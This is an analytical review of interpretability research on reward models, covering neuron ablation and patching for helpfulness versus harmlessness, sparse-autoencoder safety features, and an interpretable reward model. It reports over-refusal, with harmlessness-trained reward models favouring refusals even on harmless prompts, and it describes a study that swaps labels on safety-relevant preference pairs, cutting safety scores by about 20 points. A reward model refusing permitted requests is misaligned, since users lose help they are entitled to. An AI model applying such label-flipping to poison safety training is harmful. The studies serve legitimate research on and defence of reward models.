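In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked at individual neurons. They started with three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each of these six language models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part or both, with three random seeds for each training set, producing 54 reward models.

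Models trained on both parts usually did worse on a task than the specialists that suited it, which Tanwar and Atanasova describe as tension between the two objectives. Results on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, suggest a more favorable view:

| Trained for | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right | Average of the two |
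|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The specialists prefer refusals, or answers, almost regardless of the prompt. Only the models trained on both had learned much about when to refuse.

To find the neurons that matter for each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova ran the helpfulness specialists on helpfulness data and the harmlessness specialists on harmlessness data. In each model, they selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest average activation and set them to zero. In the harmlessness specialists, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 13 points and raised it on helpfulness tasks by about 1. In the helpfulness specialists, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by 5. They conclude that the neurons for each objective promote it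 and often suppress the other.

A simpler explanation for the mirrored pattern is that ablation just makes the scores less informative. That would make a model that is usually right less accurate and one that is usually wrong more accurate, without any neuron suppressing anything. Where a task has two possible answers, nearly every change moved accuracy towards 50%. Helpfulness specialists fell from 87% to 69% on one set of ordinary instructions and rose from 12% to 27% on the XSTest prompts that call for a refusal. Harmlessness specialists fell from 99% to 71% on those refusal prompts and rose from 6% to 33% on the XSTest prompts that call for an answer.

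The ablation method also matters. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced neurons' values with zeros because using their average values gave much more variable results. For the SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters trained on both objectives, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 51% with zeros and 7% with averages. A model that has lost all relevant information should still get about half the pairs right, so 7% means that the averages reversed most rankings or produced ties that counted as errors. The averages apparently put the model in a stranger state than zeros did, though they may seem the more natural replacement.

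### Neurons that both objectives use

The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. This baseline is high because the selected neurons are concentrated in the later layers. If they were spread evenly, two random sets, each containing 10% of the neurons, would overlap by about 5%.

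Some of the overlap above 30% may be unrelated to preferences. Both specialists started from the same language model, and some of its neurons may be highly active on almost any text. Such neurons would be in both sets even if training had not changed them. Comparing each set with the most active neurons of the original language model would show how much of the overlap existed before this training.

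Tanwar and Atanasova then removed three groups of neurons from the models trained on both objectives: those in both sets, and those unique to each set. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The middle columns average the published results for five harmlessness tasks where refusing is right and two where answering is right.

| Neurons removed | All harmlessness tasks | Refusing is right | Answering is right | All helpfulness tasks |
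|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −13.0 | −4.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −4.7 | +7.9 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

Removing the shared neurons did the most damage, but that group is probably also the largest. If each original set contains 10% of all neurons and the overlap is 50%, the shared group contains 6.7% and each of the other groups 3.3%. Removing twice as many neurons would probably do more damage whatever those neurons do. The paper does not give exact sizes, and it puts the shared group at under 5%, which does not fit its other figures.

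On tasks where refusing is right, removing the shared neurons caused less than three times the loss that removing the harmlessness-only neurons did, and much of that difference could come from the shared group being larger. Size alone would not obviously explain the ratio across all harmlessness tasks, which was over eight, but that ratio is misleading because the losses and gains from removing the harmlessness-only neurons nearly cancel out. Removing a random half of the shared neurons would be a fairer comparison.

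The gain of 7.9 points is the best evidence in the study that the objectives oppose each other. On the two tasks where the model should answer, removing the harmlessness-only neurons raised accuracy from 55% to 65% and from 62% to 68%. Both results moved away from 50%, which a loss of information alone would not explain. These neurons apparently push the model towards refusing, even when it should answer. This is a conflict between the objectives, but it comes from neurons they do not share.

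Tanwar and Atanasova base their case for conflict within the shared neurons on patching. They ran a specialist and a model trained on both objectives on the same text, then copied the specialist's activations into the other model. For each task, they gave a score of +1 if patches from the two kinds of specialist changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The averages were:

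| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Unique to one objective | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, for comparison with unique | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, the value of −0.500 means that the two patches had opposite effects about three times as often as they had the same effect. Random neurons tended to produce changes in the same direction, perhaps because any foreign activations damage the model, so the contrast with random neurons is larger than −0.500 alone suggests. On helpfulness tasks, the value is practically zero (−0.039), so the evidence of conflict is limited to harmlessness tasks. The measure also ignores the size of the changes, so a change of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 20.

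A shared neuron could have opposite effects even if it represents the same thing in every model, so these effects also do not establish Tanwar and Atanasova's interpretation that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations. Suppose a neuron detects refusals in all three models, with an activation of 5 in the harmlessness specialist, 1 in the helpfulness specialist and 3 in the model trained on both. Copying the 5 into the model trained on both would favor refusals, and copying the 1 would favor answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which texts activate each neuron in each model.

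The study did not train any model for truthfulness, and it counted its test of factual accuracy as a helpfulness task. All three kinds of model scored between 27% and 33% on that test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four responses. The conflicts between truthfulness and the other two criteria remain untested at this level.

### Breaking a hidden state into features

A single neuron is often active for several unrelated reasons, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder tries to describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features, each with its own direction, from a list of many thousands:

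z = TopK( W (h − c) )

h ≈ c + Σ z_i f_i

Here h is the hidden state, c is a constant list of numbers, f_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its strength. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, c and the directions to make the sum as close as possible to h. If only two features are active, with strengths of 4 and 1, then h ≈ c + 4f_1 + f_2. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, or have a language model do this.

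Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the hidden states of reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. These models had learned from about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. For each feature, the researchers added up its strength over all chosen responses (H⁺) and all rejected ones (H⁻) and calculated

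contrast = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating.

They used these features to find the preference pairs in which the chosen response was most clearly the safer one. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. With 5% of pairs swapped, the scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench were:

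| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Selected by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Selecting pairs with the features lowered the safety score by about 20 points and left the chat score intact, while selecting them by the gap between the two responses' scores lowered both. When GPT-4o-mini selected the pairs, the smaller model's safety score barely fell (91.9). The features therefore identify pairs that teach a reward model about safety. Searching for refusals might also work, since the safer response in such pairs is often a refusal, but the comparison did not include this method.

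The same features can also help clean the data. Removing the 4% of pairs whose chosen response looked least safe by this measure raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. RewardBench's safety section has 740 pairs, so these gains are 14 and 12 pairs, not much more than chance variation. But the method beat random removal at all five removal rates in both models, so a small real gain is plausible.

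Both experiments change the training data, not the model's internals. They show that the features help find influential pairs, but not that the original model's score depended on the features. Shi and colleagues also report steering experiments, which change features directly, but describe them as preliminary.

### How far to trust a feature's name

GPT-4o and human raters gave the same safety rating to over 80% of 500 randomly selected features, and their ratings never differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. This shows that GPT-4o can tell whether a feature has to do with safety, but not that the feature's description is right.

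Two of the seven features that Shi and colleagues present in detail have doubtful titles or descriptions. GPT-4o described the feature with the largest contrast as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet the feature was more active in chosen responses, which are usually the safer ones. It may be active when a response refuses to produce such material. Another feature is titled "harmful or unsafe content" and listed as unsafe, although its human and machine descriptions both have it active when a response stresses avoiding harm. A label can be right about the topic but wrong about whether the response promotes or avoids harm, which matters a great deal when the feature is used to explain a score.

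The paper also includes UMAP plots of the feature directions, where features for safe and unsafe behavior form separate clusters. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that safety features occupy a small region of the feature space. UMAP does not reliably preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters, so this claim needs checking against the cosine similarities between directions in the full space.

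Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, went further and built the features into the score itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes the last token's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, and adds up the results:

r = Σ z_i w_i

The version based on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. A feature named "calculations and programming" has a weight of 0.000801, and one named "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877. If their strengths were 500 and 200 (invented values), the first would add 0.40 to the score and the second would subtract 0.18.

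No later computation can change the effect of these terms, as it can for the contributions in an ordinary reward model. So setting one feature's strength to zero, with the others held fixed, changes the score by exactly z_i w_i. The explanation is faithful at this last step by construction, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed each strength.

This also means that changing a weight is a weak test. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses. The formula guarantees that scores change only where the feature is active, so the experiment shows only that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts. That is useful to know, but it does not confirm that the feature is named correctly.

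The feature names are again the weak point. GPT-4o chose them from texts that activate the features, and some of those texts do not fit the names. The feature named "ethical considerations" is active for advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also for a closing line that invites further questions. A feature named for derogatory and offensive content is active for a mild joke about three men in a bar. One could test a name by writing new texts with and without the named quality and checking whether the name predicts when the feature is active.

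SARM does not seem to lose accuracy by using named features. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model, which has nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. These scores don't show that the features are named correctly, because a mislabelled feature can still help predict preferences.

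### Why the cosines show no conflict

Nadaf's cosine similarities show no conflict between the helpfulness and safety directions in Skywork or ArmoRM, but Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete within the same neurons. Both findings could be right, because the studies differ in almost every respect.

One difference is the size of the models. Skywork and ArmoRM have about 8 billion parameters, and the cost of training on both objectives may shrink as models grow. The table compares the specialists' average accuracy on HH-RLHF with that of the models trained on both objectives:

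| Language model | Specialists | Trained on both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

In SmolLM2, the difference almost disappears at 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-2 does not follow this trend, but the results for its largest version varied a lot between seeds. Small models may have to use the same neurons for both objectives because they have few of them. If so, the conflict would be weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter model.

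Harmlessness also means something different in the training data. Judging by the specialists, harmlessness in HH-RLHF means preferring refusals almost everywhere, which is bound to conflict with helpfulness. Nadaf took his safety pairs from RewardBench, where answering is right for 250 of the 740 safety prompts. If his sample had a similar mix, about a third of the pairs would have shifted the safety direction towards answering and so towards helpfulness.

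Finally, the cosine and ablation measures can disagree even in the same model. The cosine between average directions also reflects general response quality, which can hide a conflict over refusals. The ablation results separate tasks where refusing is right from tasks where answering is right, and the clearest sign of conflict appears only with that split.

The simplest way to find out which difference matters would be to calculate the cosines in Tanwar and Atanasova's models, with separate safety directions for prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered. If the cosine between helpfulness and refusing is clearly negative in their models and positive in Skywork, the models differ. If it is positive in both, the cosine probably doesn't show a conflict that ablation can detect.

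The reverse experiment would remove neurons from Skywork, using comparison groups of the same size and similar average activation. If the conflict is real, accuracy on one kind of prompt should rise further above 50% while accuracy on the other falls, as happened with the harmlessness-only neurons.
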